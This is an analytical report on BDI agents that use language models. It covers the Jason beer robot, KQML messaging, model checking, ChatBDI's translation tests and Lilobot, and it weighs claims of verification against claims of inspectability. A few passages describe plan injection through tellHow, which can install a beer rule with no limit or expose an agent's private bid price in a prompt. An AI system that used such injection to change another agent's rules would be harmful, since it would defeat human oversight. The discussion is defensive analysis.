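# Implemented BDI agents that use language models, and what their authors claim about verifiability

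## What a BDI agent is, and what it means to verify one

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions from three kinds of stored data: beliefs about its surroundings, desires or goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. The idea comes from philosophy, where Michael Bratman used it in the 1980s to explain how people plan. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave it a formal logic and a program design in the 1990s, and several programming languages now implement it. Classical BDI agents contain no neural network, but since 2023 researchers have been attaching language models to them, hoping for programs that can handle ordinary sentences and still make decisions that a person can read, trace and perhaps prove things about.

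*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) defines the three terms. Beliefs are the agent's information about its environment, which it updates each time it senses something. Desires are its objectives. Programmers more often speak of goals, which are desires that the agent has adopted and that do not conflict with one another. Intentions are the course of action the agent is carrying out after deciding which goal to pursue and how. These terms do not imply that the program has a mind. "The robot believes the fridge is empty" means that the robot's belief base contains an entry to that effect, which a programmer can inspect.

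An agent built entirely around a language model has no explicitly programmed beliefs, goals or plans to inspect. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts traditional agents, which run on these, with language-model agents, whose behaviour comes from pre-trained weights and is shaped by prompts, memory stores and tools.

### One turn of the cycle

A conventional program, the BDI interpreter, works through the stored data in a loop. Omicini, in *AgentSpeak(L) & Jason*, reproduces the loop that Rao and Georgeff published in 1995. The program derives options from a queue of waiting events, picks among them, adds its picks to the intentions and executes. It then fetches new events and drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible. Later interpreters refine this without changing its shape. In Jason, the interpreter most used to run an extended form of the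 BDI language AgentSpeak(L), a turn goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect events. The interpreter reads the sensors and the mailbox.
2. Update beliefs. It adds and removes entries to match what came in. Every such change, and every new goal, joins the queue as an event.
3. Select a plan. It takes one event, finds the plan rules written for that event, keeps those whose conditions hold under the current beliefs, and chooses one of them (by default the first in the program text). The chosen rule becomes an intention.
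4. Execute a step. It carries out one step of one intention and starts again.

Since only one step runs per turn, an agent can have several intentions in progress and can react to news between two actions.

### A plan rule, and a robot that fetches beer

Jason's standard teaching example is a domestic robot. It takes requests for beer from its owner, fetches bottles from the fridge, orders more from a supermarket when stock runs out, and obeys a daily limit laid down by a Department of Health. Its main plan rule, shortened here and with comments added, looks like this:

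```
+!has(owner,beer)                                // triggering event
   : available(beer,fridge) & not too_much(beer) // context condition
   <- !at(robot,fridge);                         // body: a subgoal
      open(fridge); get(beer); close(fridge);    // three actions
      !at(robot,owner);                          // another subgoal
      hand_in(beer); ...                         // last action
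```

The triggering event is a new goal, that the owner should have a beer. The plus sign marks an addition and the exclamation mark a goal. The context condition holds if the robot believes there is beer in the fridge and cannot derive that the owner has had too much. The body contains both actions, which the robot performs, and subgoals such as being at the fridge, for which the interpreter must find further plan rules. After handing over the bottle, the robot checks that the owner has it and records the date and time. Together, the plan rules make up the agent's plan library.

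A logical rule determines whether `too_much(beer)` holds by counting today's records and comparing the total with the stored limit of 10. If that limit prevents the main rule from running, the goal fails, and a separate plan rule for the failure sends the owner an apology citing the Department of Health.

This code has a slip, at least in the listing that Yan and colleagues print. The rule checks whether the number of beers recorded is greater than 10, and the robot records each beer only after delivering it. When the owner has had ten beers, the count is not yet greater than 10, so the robot brings an eleventh. It refuses the twelfth, explaining that it may not give more than 10 a day. The rules are a few lines long and anyone can read them, but to notice the slip a reader has to consider the case of exactly ten beers.

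Yan and colleagues also give an example log of a refusal, which shows what "inspectable" means in practice. The log lists the owner's message, the new goal, the one available plan rule with its condition, the creation of an intention, and the sending of the apology. In the final line, the interpreter removes the goal as "achieved", although the owner has no beer. Jason does this once the plan for a goal finishes, whether or not the world matches the goal's wording. In a second, more abstract account of the same kind of episode, the goal "cannot be accomplished" and a failure plan takes over. Both accounts are accurate if the reader knows the conventions, but someone relying on the log alone could easily think the owner got a beer.

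### Messages between agents

BDI agents commonly exchange messages in KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), a format from the 1990s. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando's *Let Me Talk to You!* describes messages in Jason's variant as having a sender, a receiver, a performative and content. The performative specifies the kind of act the message performs. Five performatives matter for hybrid agents.

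| Performative | Effect on the receiver | Example with the robot as receiver |
|---|---|---|
| `tell` | Adds the content to its beliefs, labelled with the sender | The supermarket reports a delivery |
| `achieve` | Adds the content to its goals | The owner requests `has(owner,beer)` |
| `askOne` | No change; it replies with one matching belief | A query about `limit(beer,X)` returns `limit(beer,10)` |
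| `askHow` | No change; it replies with a plan rule for the event named | A query about `+!has(owner,beer)` returns the rule above |
| `tellHow` | Adds a plan rule to its plan library | Another agent supplies a rule for serving wine |

A message's effect depends on its performative as much as its content. If the robot receives `has(owner,beer)` with `achieve`, it sets off for the fridge, but with `tell` it comes to believe that the owner already has a beer. The label on a belief acquired through `tell` lets a programmer treat it differently from the robot's own observations.

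`tellHow` has the deepest effect because it changes the agent's program. A sender could give the robot a beer-fetching rule with no daily limit in its context condition, and proofs about the old plan library would not extend to the new one. ChatBDI, which Gatti and colleagues built to translate between people and Jason agents, uses `tellHow` to install its own plan rules in other agents.

Bădică and colleagues point out that a language model on its own has no true equivalent of `tell`. If someone puts a new fact in the prompt, the model will use it for that session but not for the next user. The closest thing to revising a belief is retraining the model on the fact, which is slow, expensive and affects the whole model. Designers can come closer to `tell` by adding an external memory, but the lasting belief is then stored in that memory, which the model reads as text.

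### What a model checker establishes

Model checking automatically searches all of a system's possible executions for one that breaks a stated property, whereas testing tries only some of them. The search is exhaustive only within the description of the system and its inputs that the model checker is given. If the property fails, the model checker can return an execution that breaks it.

For a robot in a house, "all possible executions" would seem to include everything a house can do. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid this by changing the question. An ordinary safety property has the form

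$$\Box\,\neg\mathit{bad}$$

where $\Box$ means "at every future moment": nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with

$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}_{agent}\,\neg\mathit{bad}$$

where $\mathbf{B}_{agent}$ means "the agent believes that". At every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is the case. (They gloss the formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker, since an agent with no opinion would satisfy the gloss and fail the formula.) They treat promises of success the same way, so that "the good outcome eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes it has happened".

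The analysts first go through the agent's program to find every perception that could reach it. The model checker then feeds the agent all combinations of these perceptions, without assuming which are likely, and follows each resulting chain of decisions. This guarantees that, whatever information arrives, the agent never deliberately picks an option it believes to be unsafe. If the analysts know something about the environment, such as that two sensor readings never occur together, they can add it as an explicit assumption. Even for a single agent, the model checker has to examine a very large number of cases.

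The search can be done on a model, which is a separate formal description of the agent, or on the program itself. Checking a model relies on the description matching the code. Java Pathfinder checks Java programs directly by running them on a modified virtual machine that can explore every execution path. Dennis and colleagues prefer to check the program where possible because the agent's code doesn't have to be translated into a model, though they note that this is typically much slower.

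One property to check is that the robot never selects the main plan rule while its beliefs imply `too_much(beer)`. This holds because the rule's context condition rules it out. Another is that the robot never comes to believe it has served more than ten beers today. This fails, and a model checker would find the run with eleven. Neither result covers cases where the robot's record-keeping fails or the owner walks to the fridge. Dennis and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects.

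### Verified, checked, measured, inspectable

Papers on hybrid agents make claims of four kinds about correctness, often in neighbouring sentences, and each needs different evidence.

A claim of formal verification needs a stated property, the agent's code or a description of the agent, the set of inputs considered, and a completed proof or search. For example, the claim could be that the robot never selects the main rule while believing `too_much(beer)`, whatever sequence of perceptions it receives.

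A runtime check tests a single output or action as the system runs. For example, a filter might reject any incoming message that names a goal the robot has no plan rule for. This can stop a bad message from doing harm, but it shows only whether that message passed that test. The filter will still accept a well-formed request that the owner never made.

Testing measures how often a component succeeds on a sample, such as how many sentences out of a hundred it correctly turns into messages. This is usually the best evidence available for a neural component, and it can be good evidence, but the success rate is specific to the sample, model version and settings used.

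Another claim is that an agent is inspectable, or the closely related claim that it is explainable. The evidence is that a person can see the beliefs, plan rules and log entries behind a decision. Yan and colleagues write that BDI designs "in principle" support explainability by design, and the qualification is fair. An agent that wrongly serves an eleventh beer can still produce a complete and accurate log of that decision.

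Calling a program verifiable usually means only that someone could attempt a proof about it, because its language has precise enough rules of execution and perhaps a tool exists. A program is verified once someone has written down a property, checked the program against it and got a positive answer. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) cites earlier work by Rafael Bordini and others that lists verifiability among the strengths of BDI agents in general. This is a strength of the approach and doesn't mean that any particular program has been verified. The beer robot, for example, is entirely verifiable but miscounts. In a hybrid agent, "verifiable" means even less, because it normally applies only to the symbolic core, the part that runs on explicit rules, and the neural part may determine what information the core receives.

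### Where a language model can go

In this report, a hybrid system is a working implementation that has both a language model and BDI reasoning. This excludes proposals without a program and chatbots whose prompts merely mention beliefs and desires. The running system must keep beliefs, goals and committed plans as separate items and work through them in a cycle. A conventional interpreter may do this or, in the most extreme case, a language model can.

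Following the cycle around, the places for a model are these:

- at the entrance, turning a person's sentence into a KQML message, or a text or image into beliefs;
- in the belief update, deciding which stored beliefs a new one overrides;
- in generating options, proposing goals the agent might adopt;
- in the context condition, judging whether a plan applies to the present situation, as in NatBDI, an agent that holds its beliefs and plans as English sentences;
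- in choosing among several applicable plans;
- in the plan library, writing a new plan rule when none fits;
- at the exit, turning messages, plans or logs into sentences for a person;
- everywhere at once, with the model running the whole cycle.

The language model's position in the agent determines what an error looks like and how much of the agent a model checker could cover. If a model that translates the user's words into goals mistranslates "tell me whether there's any beer" as an order, the robot adopts the goal, the context condition holds, and the bottle arrives. Every decision after the translation is correct. A model that writes plan rules can instead give the robot behaviour that no programmer wrote.

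In *The Cognitive Hourglass*, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) argued for putting generative models inside the BDI cycle before most implementations of the idea existed. They took the internet's architecture as their model, in which one narrow layer, the Internet Protocol, connects many kinds of network below to many applications above. They argued that agent systems need a similar layer made of concepts people already reason with: wishes, plans for fulfilling them, constraints, explanations and facts. Language models and conventional agent platforms would sit below this layer, and users and engineers above it. They opposed what they call eliminativism, the habit of discarding higher-level concepts once a lower-level mechanism seems to work. They noted that chemists keep the laws of bonding even though physics underlies them. The research directions they list include "generative BDI architectures",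 which keep the BDI cycle and use generative AI in its key steps.

The paper presents an argument, with no program or experiment, and its authors say they cannot yet specify what the neck should contain. It also leaves a problem unsolved. If any technology can be used below the neck, a plan or belief displayed at the neck might be a readable label for a process that works quite differently. Gatti and colleagues say that a 2025 system by Giovanni Ciatto and others, which generates plans for Jason agents, implements the proposal. Alessandro Ricci and Samuele Burattini, who co-wrote the hourglass paper, also worked on that system.

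Agiollo and Omicini take up the same complaint about eliminativism in their October 2025 survey, which sorts the literature by the part of the BDI cycle that machine learning takes over. They searched five bibliographic services, followed up the references of earlier surveys, and ended with 98 works, each of which can count under several headings. Machine learning is used for planning in 62 works and for representing beliefs in 46, and 81 works use it for at least one of the two. Seven use it for belief revision, three for filtering intentions, and none for option generation. Language models appear in 50 of the 98, and 38 come with public code.

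Agiollo and Omicini suggest that few works cover some steps because those steps require checking the output, which is difficult with black-box models. That is plausible, but the zero for option generation also partly reflects how they sorted the works. As they say, many agents now generate options implicitly inside one large model, where no survey can count this step separately. The totals are also rough, since they give six works in the text on how agents represent desires but list fifteen in the accompanying table.

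More importantly, the survey counts "BDI-like" agents, meaning any whose parts can be mapped onto the BDI scheme after the fact. It includes ReAct, a method of prompting a language model to alternate written reasoning with actions, and Voyager, an agent that keeps a library of skills as text. Neither has a BDI interpreter, so the figure of 50 doesn't show how many hybrid systems exist in the stricter sense. Gatti and colleagues, writing the same year, knew of only two systems besides their own that joined a large language model to Jason. Of the 62 planning works, 51 generate plans, but Agiollo and Omicini find only a few that produce them in a rigorous symbolic format, and cite two. Most of the language-model planners write their plans as ordinary text, which a model checker cannot execute.

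## Translating between people and agents in ChatBDI

ChatBDI uses a language model at both the entrance and the exit of a BDI agent, while Jason runs everything in between. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025), in *ChatBDI*, described a prototype in a short abstract, and Gatti and colleagues published the full design and its tests a few months later in *Let Me Talk to You!* They wanted a translator that would work with any Jason program, including old ones whose programmers never expected a person to join the conversation. (The nearest earlier system, a robot by Laurent Frering and colleagues, understands a single command.)

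Before ChatBDI, people could talk to Jason agents through intent classifiers. Gatti and Mascardi (2022), in *Towards VEsNA, a Framework for Managing Virtual Environments via Natural Language Agents*, used Google's Dialogflow. A developer lists the kinds of sentence the system should recognise, called intents, writes example sentences for each, and marks the words that carry details, such as the name of an object. Dialogflow then assigns each incoming sentence to an intent and extracts the details. A bridge called Dial4JaCa adds the result to a Jason agent's beliefs, which triggers a plan rule. Gatti and Mascardi (2023) published a journal article on VEsNA, and in the same year Débora Engelmann and colleagues presented MAIDS, a dialogue framework that extends Dial4JaCa. An intent classifier can pick the wrong intent, but only from those the developer listed. However, someone has to write new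 training sentences for every application. ChatBDI removes that work but gives up some control, and Gatti and colleagues concede that Dial4JaCa is more reliable in a specialised domain such as hospital bed allocation.

### Preparing the agents

An intermediary called ChatBDInt handles the translation. It is a Jason agent itself, so it can send and receive KQML. Before the conversation starts, it uses `tellHow` to send plan rules for three purposes to every other agent:

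- `ProvideContext` makes the agent report its vocabulary on request.
- `ProvideAllPlans` makes it hand over its plan library, so that ChatBDI can describe the agent's plans to a user.
- `ManageMsgFailure` makes it report messages that it cannot process.

Gatti and colleagues call this step "chattification". It leaves the source files unchanged but gives the running agent rules that its programmer did not write.

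The vocabulary consists of the agent's current beliefs, the beliefs that appear in its context conditions, and the triggering events of its plan rules. For instance, ChatBDInt would collect `available(beer,fridge)`, `too_much(beer)` and `has(owner,beer)` from the beer robot's main rule. It needs the conditions as well as the current beliefs because a rule can depend on a belief the agent does not yet hold.

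Gatti and colleagues demonstrated ChatBDI on existing programs, since a program written for the demonstration might have suited the translator too well. In the beer robot program, they kept the agents' code but changed how the agents connect to their environment. An auction program needed only small adjustments, such as delays at start-up, and a human bidder then won the auction with his second bid. For a house-building program, they added two plan rules to the client agent so that it could receive and answer a request to build a house. One sentence from the user then started an auction among building companies and got the house built. ChatBDI can therefore connect a person to an old program without changes to the agents' code, but it gives the agents no new abilities, so someone has to write a plan rule for any request that the existing rules don't handle.

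### One sentence on its way to an agent

Suppose that a user, giacomo, wants to inform an agent, maria, of a 255-euro bid for the flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. He types this as an ordinary sentence addressed to @maria. The correct message has giacomo as its sender, maria as its receiver, `tell` as its performative, and this content:

```
bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)
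```

The word before the bracket is the functor, and the items inside are its arguments. No one could tell from the sentence alone that maria's program expects six arguments in this order, so ChatBDI has to get that information from maria.

1. **Collect the vocabulary.** ChatBDInt sends maria an `achieve` message that starts the injected `ProvideContext` rule, and maria replies with its vocabulary. This includes beliefs about other bids, such as `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)` and `bid(flight, june, 2, From, To, Price)`. In Jason a capital initial marks a variable, which is a blank that matches anything.
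2. **Find the nearest entry.** ChatBDInt compares the sentence with each entry in the vocabulary and keeps the closest, provided it is close enough. Otherwise the user sees a "not understood" notice and the process stops.
3. **Classify the performative.** The language model decides whether the sentence gives information, asks for information or requests an action. Here the answer should be `tell`.
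4. **Generate the content.** The language model receives the sentence and the nearest entry, with an instruction to modify the entry to fit the sentence. It should keep `bid` and replace the date, cities and price.
5. **Deliver the message.** ChatBDInt sends it to maria in giacomo's name. Jason adds the content to maria's beliefs with the label `source(giacomo)`, and the new belief may trigger one of maria's plan rules.

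(Published descriptions differ on whether the performative or the nearest entry comes first.)

The comparison in the second step relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small neural network computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. ChatBDI uses the cosine measure, which as a distance normally has the form

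$$d(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{v}) = 1-\frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the embedding of the sentence and $\mathbf{v}$ that of a vocabulary entry. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If the user addresses all the agents at once, ChatBDInt searches their combined vocabularies.

Gatti and colleagues describe the distance threshold as a safeguard. It can stop a sentence that resembles nothing in the agent's vocabulary, such as a question to maria about the weather. It is much less useful when a sentence has a familiar subject but an unfamiliar meaning. For example, a request to ignore the Athens bid would probably land close to `bid`, pass the threshold, and go on to the language model. The paper doesn't report the threshold's value or how often it rejected a sentence in the tests.

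The injected failure rule is similarly limited. It lets maria report a message that it cannot process, so that giacomo can rephrase, but it does not catch a bid with the wrong price, which maria can process easily. ChatBDI also does not show giacomo the KQML message to confirm before delivery. The resulting belief is labelled with giacomo as its source, and a programmer who inspects maria's beliefs later will find no sign that a language model wrote the content.

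### The way back

When an agent sends a message to a person, ChatBDInt uses the language model to turn it into a sentence. This direction is easier, because the message already specifies its performative and programmers tend to choose meaningful English names. If maria sent the flight bid to giacomo, the model would only have to put a date, two cities and a number into words, although it would have to infer that 255 is a price. Users can also read the agents' messages to one another this way. In the auction, the human bidder could follow the other agents' bids.

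The tests cover only the translation from English to KQML, so they don't measure how often the translation from KQML back to English is accurate. In a table comparing types of conversational software, Gatti and colleagues write that the agent's intent "may be distorted" and list this as a weakness of the type ChatBDI belongs to.

### The tests

To test the translation into KQML, Gatti and colleagues compiled a new set of English sentences, each labelled with its correct performative and content. The set covers ten domains, including cooking, banking and car control, with 20 to 30 sentences in each. The researchers ran open models on a 2021 MacBook Pro at six temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. They scored the three steps separately.

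| Step | Average over models and settings | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right vocabulary entry | 82.9% | 87.3% (all-minilm:33m) |
| Classifying the performative | 63.6% | above 90% (qwen3:8b) |
| Generating exactly the right content | 25.2% | 45% (qwen2.5:7b) |
| Performative and content both right | 17.5% | no figure |

Finding the entry took 55 milliseconds on average. The two steps that use the language model took 1.4 and 9.3 seconds, so a user with this laptop would wait almost 11 seconds for each sentence to reach the agent. Accuracy in finding the entry exceeded 90% in some domains, including cooking, and was lower in house building and staff management, where the wording varied more.

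The paper gives the first result as an average over 3,435 sentences, but the ten domains contain only 229. Since 3,435 is exactly 15 times 229, the researchers almost certainly ran the same 229 sentences through 15 configurations, although they don't say which 15. The performative result covers some 96,000 items, which would be about 420 passes through the set. Repeating the sentences is a good way to compare models and settings, but it doesn't show how ChatBDI would handle sentences that other people might type. Even if the 229 were a random sample of users' sentences, which they aren't because the researchers assembled them, the averages could be off by about five percentage points in either direction.

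The paper gives no figure for the whole route from sentence to correct message. The 17.5% comes close, but the content test gave the language model some help. It supplied vocabulary entries that already had the correct functor, whereas in real use the model gets whatever entry the embedding search has found. If a wrong entry always ruins the message, and if errors in the search are independent of errors in the later steps, the overall rate is

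$$0.829 \times 0.175 \approx 0.145$$

or about one sentence in seven. Independence is an assumption, and the errors probably go together a little, since a sentence that is hard to match is likely to be hard to translate as well. There is a hint of this in the later steps. If performative and content errors were independent, both would be right in 0.636 × 0.252, or 16.0%, of cases, and the tests found 17.5%. Correlation of this kind would push the overall rate above 14.5%, but hardly beyond the 17.5% that the models achieved with help.

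Judging the system by averages over models is also harsh, because users can pick the best model. Multiplying the best results for the three steps gives 0.873 × 0.90 × 0.45, or about 35%. This again assumes that the steps succeed independently, and it combines three different models, which the paper doesn't test. The language models were also small, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. Gatti and colleagues preferred models that were more open than GPT and could run locally. A leading model of late 2026 would very likely do much better on such short sentences, but they report no results for large hosted models.

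### Which errors change the meaning

An output can fail an exact match because of something as small as a stray quotation mark or as serious as meaning the opposite of what the user said. In one example in the paper, the output had the wrong capitalisation and quotation marks. Gatti and colleagues say that ordinary post-processing might easily correct such cases, but that subtler errors would be hard to spot and fix. The table gives invented examples of several kinds of error in the flight bid. The paper reports the first, second and fourth kinds; the swapped cities illustrate a subtler error.

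| Faulty message | What maria does with it | Could simple code repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| `tell`, `bid(flight, december, 15, "Paris", "Athens", 255)` | Stores a belief that rules about `paris` and `athens` will not match | Yes, by removing capitals and quotation marks |
| `tell`, `bid(flight, december, 15, From, To, 255)` | Treats the bid as covering every route | Not without going back to the sentence |
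| `tell`, `bid(flight, december, 15, athens, paris, 255)` | Stores a bid for the opposite direction | No |
| `askOne`, `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)` | Looks for the bid among its beliefs and stores nothing | No |

Even the formatting errors matter until someone repairs them. A person reads `Paris` and `paris` as the same city, but in Jason an unquoted `Paris` is a variable, so the bid would apply to flights from anywhere.

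The paper doesn't report what share of the failures are repairable. On average, outputs were 15 character insertions, deletions or replacements away from the correct one. Wrong capitals and quotation marks on two city names add only six. This suggests that many failures go beyond formatting, although a few very long outputs could also raise the average. Small distances can also reflect serious errors, such as a wrong digit in the price.

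The scoring may be too lenient about wrong numbers. Before comparing an output with the correct answer, the researchers removed what they call formatting noise, a step that included "number masking". If this has its usual meaning, that a placeholder replaces every number, then a bid of 225 euros instead of 255 would count as exactly right, even though price matters most in an auction.

Most of the performative errors came from questions phrased as statements and from imperatives that ask for information. The paper's example is a sentence containing the word "tell" that the model should have classified as a question. Such an error can give an agent a false belief. If giacomo types "Tell me if there is a bid for the Athens flight" and the model chooses `tell`, maria adds the belief that there is such a bid, with giacomo as its source, instead of searching its beliefs for one.

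### No test of commands

The performatives listed for the tests are `tell`, `askOne` and `askAll` (which requests every matching belief instead of one). The list omits `achieve`, which gives an agent a goal and so makes it act. This is odd, because ChatBDI's translator can choose `achieve`, and the test domains include a domestic robot, a robot assistant and car control, where users would probably give orders. The first step of the tests also looked for the nearest belief, while a command would normally have to match a plan rule's triggering event.

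The house-building demonstration shows that a user's request can set an agent to work, but one successful case doesn't indicate how often ChatBDI would recognise a command, pick the right goal and fill in the details correctly. There is also no figure for the more dangerous mistake of taking a question for an order, such as sending the beer robot to the fridge when its owner only asked about the stock. The 63.6% result for performatives covers only telling two kinds of question from a statement, so it doesn't show how well the system would perform if it also had to recognise orders.

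### Coherence with the agent's logic

Gatti and colleagues argue that the agent's own symbols restrict the language model, because the model writes the message only after the embedding search has matched the sentence to the agent's vocabulary. They describe this coupling as "ensuring coherence with the agent's logic and behavior".

If coherence means that the message uses terms the agent understands, the search makes this more likely but doesn't ensure it. The language model receives the chosen entry in its prompt but may not follow it. In the tests, some outputs had the wrong functor even though the model had been given entries with the right one. According to the published algorithm, ChatBDInt then sends the output to the agent without comparing it with the entry. A few lines of conventional code could reject any message whose functor or number of arguments differs from the entry's. With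 this runtime check, the claim would hold in this limited sense of coherence.

The check would not help with the performative, which determines whether the agent learns something, answers or acts. In the algorithm, the model infers the performative from the user's sentence alone, so the agent's vocabulary does not restrict the choice. If coherence means that the message matches what the user meant, the test results contradict the claim of coherence.

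ChatBDI does not change Jason's reasoning cycle, so once a message arrives, the agent still decides what to do by its own rules. A programmer can trace that decision even if the message was wrong.

The researchers' warnings are more cautious than the word "ensuring". In the full paper's comparison table, which they describe as heuristic rather than empirical, they write that systems combining BDI agents with language models have "no control guarantee", that translation errors are possible and that coherence over several turns is fragile. Elsewhere they write that translation may fail despite their precautions, as in any conversational system. In the earlier abstract, Gatti and colleagues said that the translations may be wrong and that the system needs fail-safe mechanisms. They also suggested that Rasa or Dialogflow, both intent-based tools, may be preferable where security is critical.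 That is sound advice, but following it would mean giving up the generality that sets ChatBDI apart.

Gatti and colleagues also name plan injection as a security risk and say that a system's owner should approve it before deployment. For example, if a bidding agent in an auction stores its maximum price as a belief, the injected rule sends that price to ChatBDInt with the rest of the vocabulary, and the price may end up in a prompt. If the language model runs locally, the information at least stays on the machine. Gatti and colleagues consider the mechanism acceptable for open-source systems and plan to add controls over which agents and what content the language model can access.

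They also plan to let users teach an agent new plan rules in plain English, by extending the translator to `tellHow`. A plan rule contains several terms that must all be right, and the best model in the tests got a single term right less than half the time.

### Newer work from the same group

The published pipeline had changed little by May 2026. *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* (Gatti, 2026), a summary of doctoral research, describes the same steps and gives no new accuracy figures. ChatBDI is now the conversational part of VEsNA, which has become a framework for agents with bodies in 3D virtual worlds. Making VEsNA stable enough for outside users remains future work. Gatti writes that the component that generates the message is "currently an LLM". The design allows it to be replaced, because ChatBDI keeps the translation code separate from the intermediary agent.

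A month later, *Talk2Prolog* (Fuciarelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) presented a possible replacement, a program that translates simple English into Prolog without a large language model. Prolog is a logic programming language with much the same notation as Jason. The program analyses the grammar of a sentence and applies fixed rules. "Bob likes coffee" has a subject, a verb and an object, so it becomes `likes(bob, coffee)`. Questions become queries, and sentences with "if" become logical rules. The program is intended to supply BDI agents with beliefs and queries.

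The researchers tested whether the translations were consistent with each other. They translated some statements and then a question about them, ran the question as a query, and checked the answer. Talk2Prolog got 88% right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 95% when it received all the sentences at once with a simple prompt, but only between 32% and 74% in the other arrangements, which included translating one sentence at a time. When it translated sentences one at a time, its choice of functors was inconsistent. If it writes `bites(spider, peter)` for a statement and uses another functor for the question about who got bitten, each translation may be reasonable on its own, but the query finds no match.

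ChatBDI faces the same difficulty because people in a chat send one sentence at a time. Its vocabulary step is a sensible response: it gives the language model the terms the agent already uses, which should make it less likely to introduce new ones. GPT-5.2 had no such list in these tests, so its scores don't show how it would perform inside ChatBDI. They also can't be compared with ChatBDI's 25.2%, because Talk2Prolog's test accepted any translation that led to the right answer, while ChatBDI's required a match with one correct message.

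Talk2Prolog gives more consistent output than a language model working sentence by sentence, but it accepts far fewer sentences. Fuciarelli and colleagues report that it is more likely than GPT-5.2 to produce faulty syntax or no output. Its rules cover only the present tense, exclude words such as "must" and "can", and limit terms to two arguments, so they cannot express maria's six-argument flight bid. The rules handle statements, questions and conditions but not commands, which the ChatBDI tests also leave out.

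## Language models at the edge of a single-purpose agent

ChatBDI's language model has to write messages for programs that ChatBDI's designers have never seen. The designer of a single-purpose agent knows every message the agent can use, and can give the model a much smaller task. The model picks a label from a list or fills in the blanks in a fixed command, and ordinary code can reject anything else. Two systems from 2025 work roughly this way: a robot that takes orders, and a simulated child that helpline volunteers practise with.

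### A robot with one command

Laurent Frering, Gerald Steinbauer-Wagner and Andreas Holzinger connected a language model to a Jason agent for a robot, and published the work in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) write in *Controlled Yet Natural* that the model translates the user's input into commands that the BDI agent can process, and generates replies that explain the robot's behaviour from the agent's state. But Gatti and colleagues write that the model translates sentences only into a predefined `goto(X,Y)` command, that the prompts were written for this one system, and that the code is closed.

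If `goto` is the only command, much of what went wrong in ChatBDI's tests cannot happen here. The model doesn't have to choose a performative or invent a functor, and a few lines of code can check that X and Y are values the robot can use. The remaining errors concern meaning. If the user says "Don't go to the loading bay until the truck has left", the model may produce a well-formed order to go to the loading bay, which the agent will treat like any other order. A request to stop or wait has no correct translation, so the designer has to give the model a way to refuse.

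The paper's title, as listed in TU Graz's staff profile *Laurent Frering*, contains the phrase "reliable human–robot interaction and explainable Artificial Intelligence". A fixed command supports reliability in one sense, since the robot receives only orders it can carry out. Users care more about how often an ordinary sentence produces the order they meant, and neither Gatti and colleagues nor Al Owayyed and colleagues cite a figure for that. The claim of explainability is reasonable because the explanation draws on the agent's actual state. But a language model still writes the sentence and could leave out the belief that mattered, so the explanations need to be tested for faithfulness. Neither "reliable" nor "explainable" is a claim of formal verification.

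### A child made of rules and numbers

*Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors* (Al Owayyed, 2026) reports that the Dutch children's helpline, De Kindertelefoon, handled about 900 conversations a day in 2024 and trained 300 new volunteers. Volunteers normally practise in pairs, with one playing the child. *Lilobot* (Grundmann, Al Owayyed and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that instead plays a child who is being bullied at school. The trainee has to follow the Five Phase Model, a common structure for helpline conversations: build rapport, clarify the child's story, set a goal, work towards it and round off. The aim is to encourage the child to seek help from someone close by, such as a teacher.

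Lilobot's beliefs differ from the beer robot's, which are either present or absent. It has 17 statements, such as that the trainee understands it, and each has a strength between 0 and 1. It also has five desires and eight actions. A turn goes like this:

1. A classifier assigns the trainee's message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as a greeting or a question about who is doing the bullying.
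2. A table of rules raises or lowers beliefs by set amounts. An expression of empathy adds 0.1 to the belief that the counsellor understands the child.
3. If the beliefs cross certain thresholds, a different desire becomes active. The active desire serves as the intention.
4. The program selects a response that fits the intention and the message, choosing at random among four hand-written versions.

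Grundmann and colleagues describe a trainee who asks what the child wants before exploring the story. The child's belief that the trainee is asking about its wish rises by a full point. Its active desire is now to have the trainee get the bullies out of school, so it asks the trainee to call the school. The helpline should not do this, and the designers included the request to show trainees what can happen when they rush a phase. The trainee refuses and suggests nothing else, so the child's belief that the trainee can help falls by 0.1, and its belief that the trainee can solve the problem falls by 0.2. The desire to end the conversation then becomes active, and the child says "Bye!"

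After the session, Lilobot shows the trainee the transcript and how each of its beliefs changed. Inspectability is useful here as feedback for the learner. Nine of the 28 helpline counsellors who tried Lilobot found it insightful to see its reasoning and how they had influenced it.

However, 22 of the 28 complained about Lilobot's understanding. The counsellors' average confidence in their skills also fell during the session, from 3.72 to 1.71 on a scale from −5 to +5. Grundmann and colleagues attribute the complaints to messages that the classifier mislabelled or failed to recognise, and to its limit of one label per message. When the classifier recognises nothing, the program replies with a stock sentence for the current desire, so a trainee who asks something unexpected may be told again that the child wants them to call the school.

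### Three jobs for the language model

Al Owayyed and colleagues kept the beliefs, rules and desires, and gave a language model the work around them.

| Part | When it runs | What the prompt contains | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | For every message | The message and the most similar labelled examples | The chosen intent sets off the rule-based update |
| Reply generation | When the message matches an intent | The message, the child's persona and current goal, and four hand-written replies to imitate | None |
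| Bypass | When no intent matches | The message, the persona and the current goal | None |

To classify a message, the program computes its embedding and finds the few nearest examples among more than 2,000 labeled ones. It puts these in the prompt, and the model either picks one of their intents or returns "unknown".

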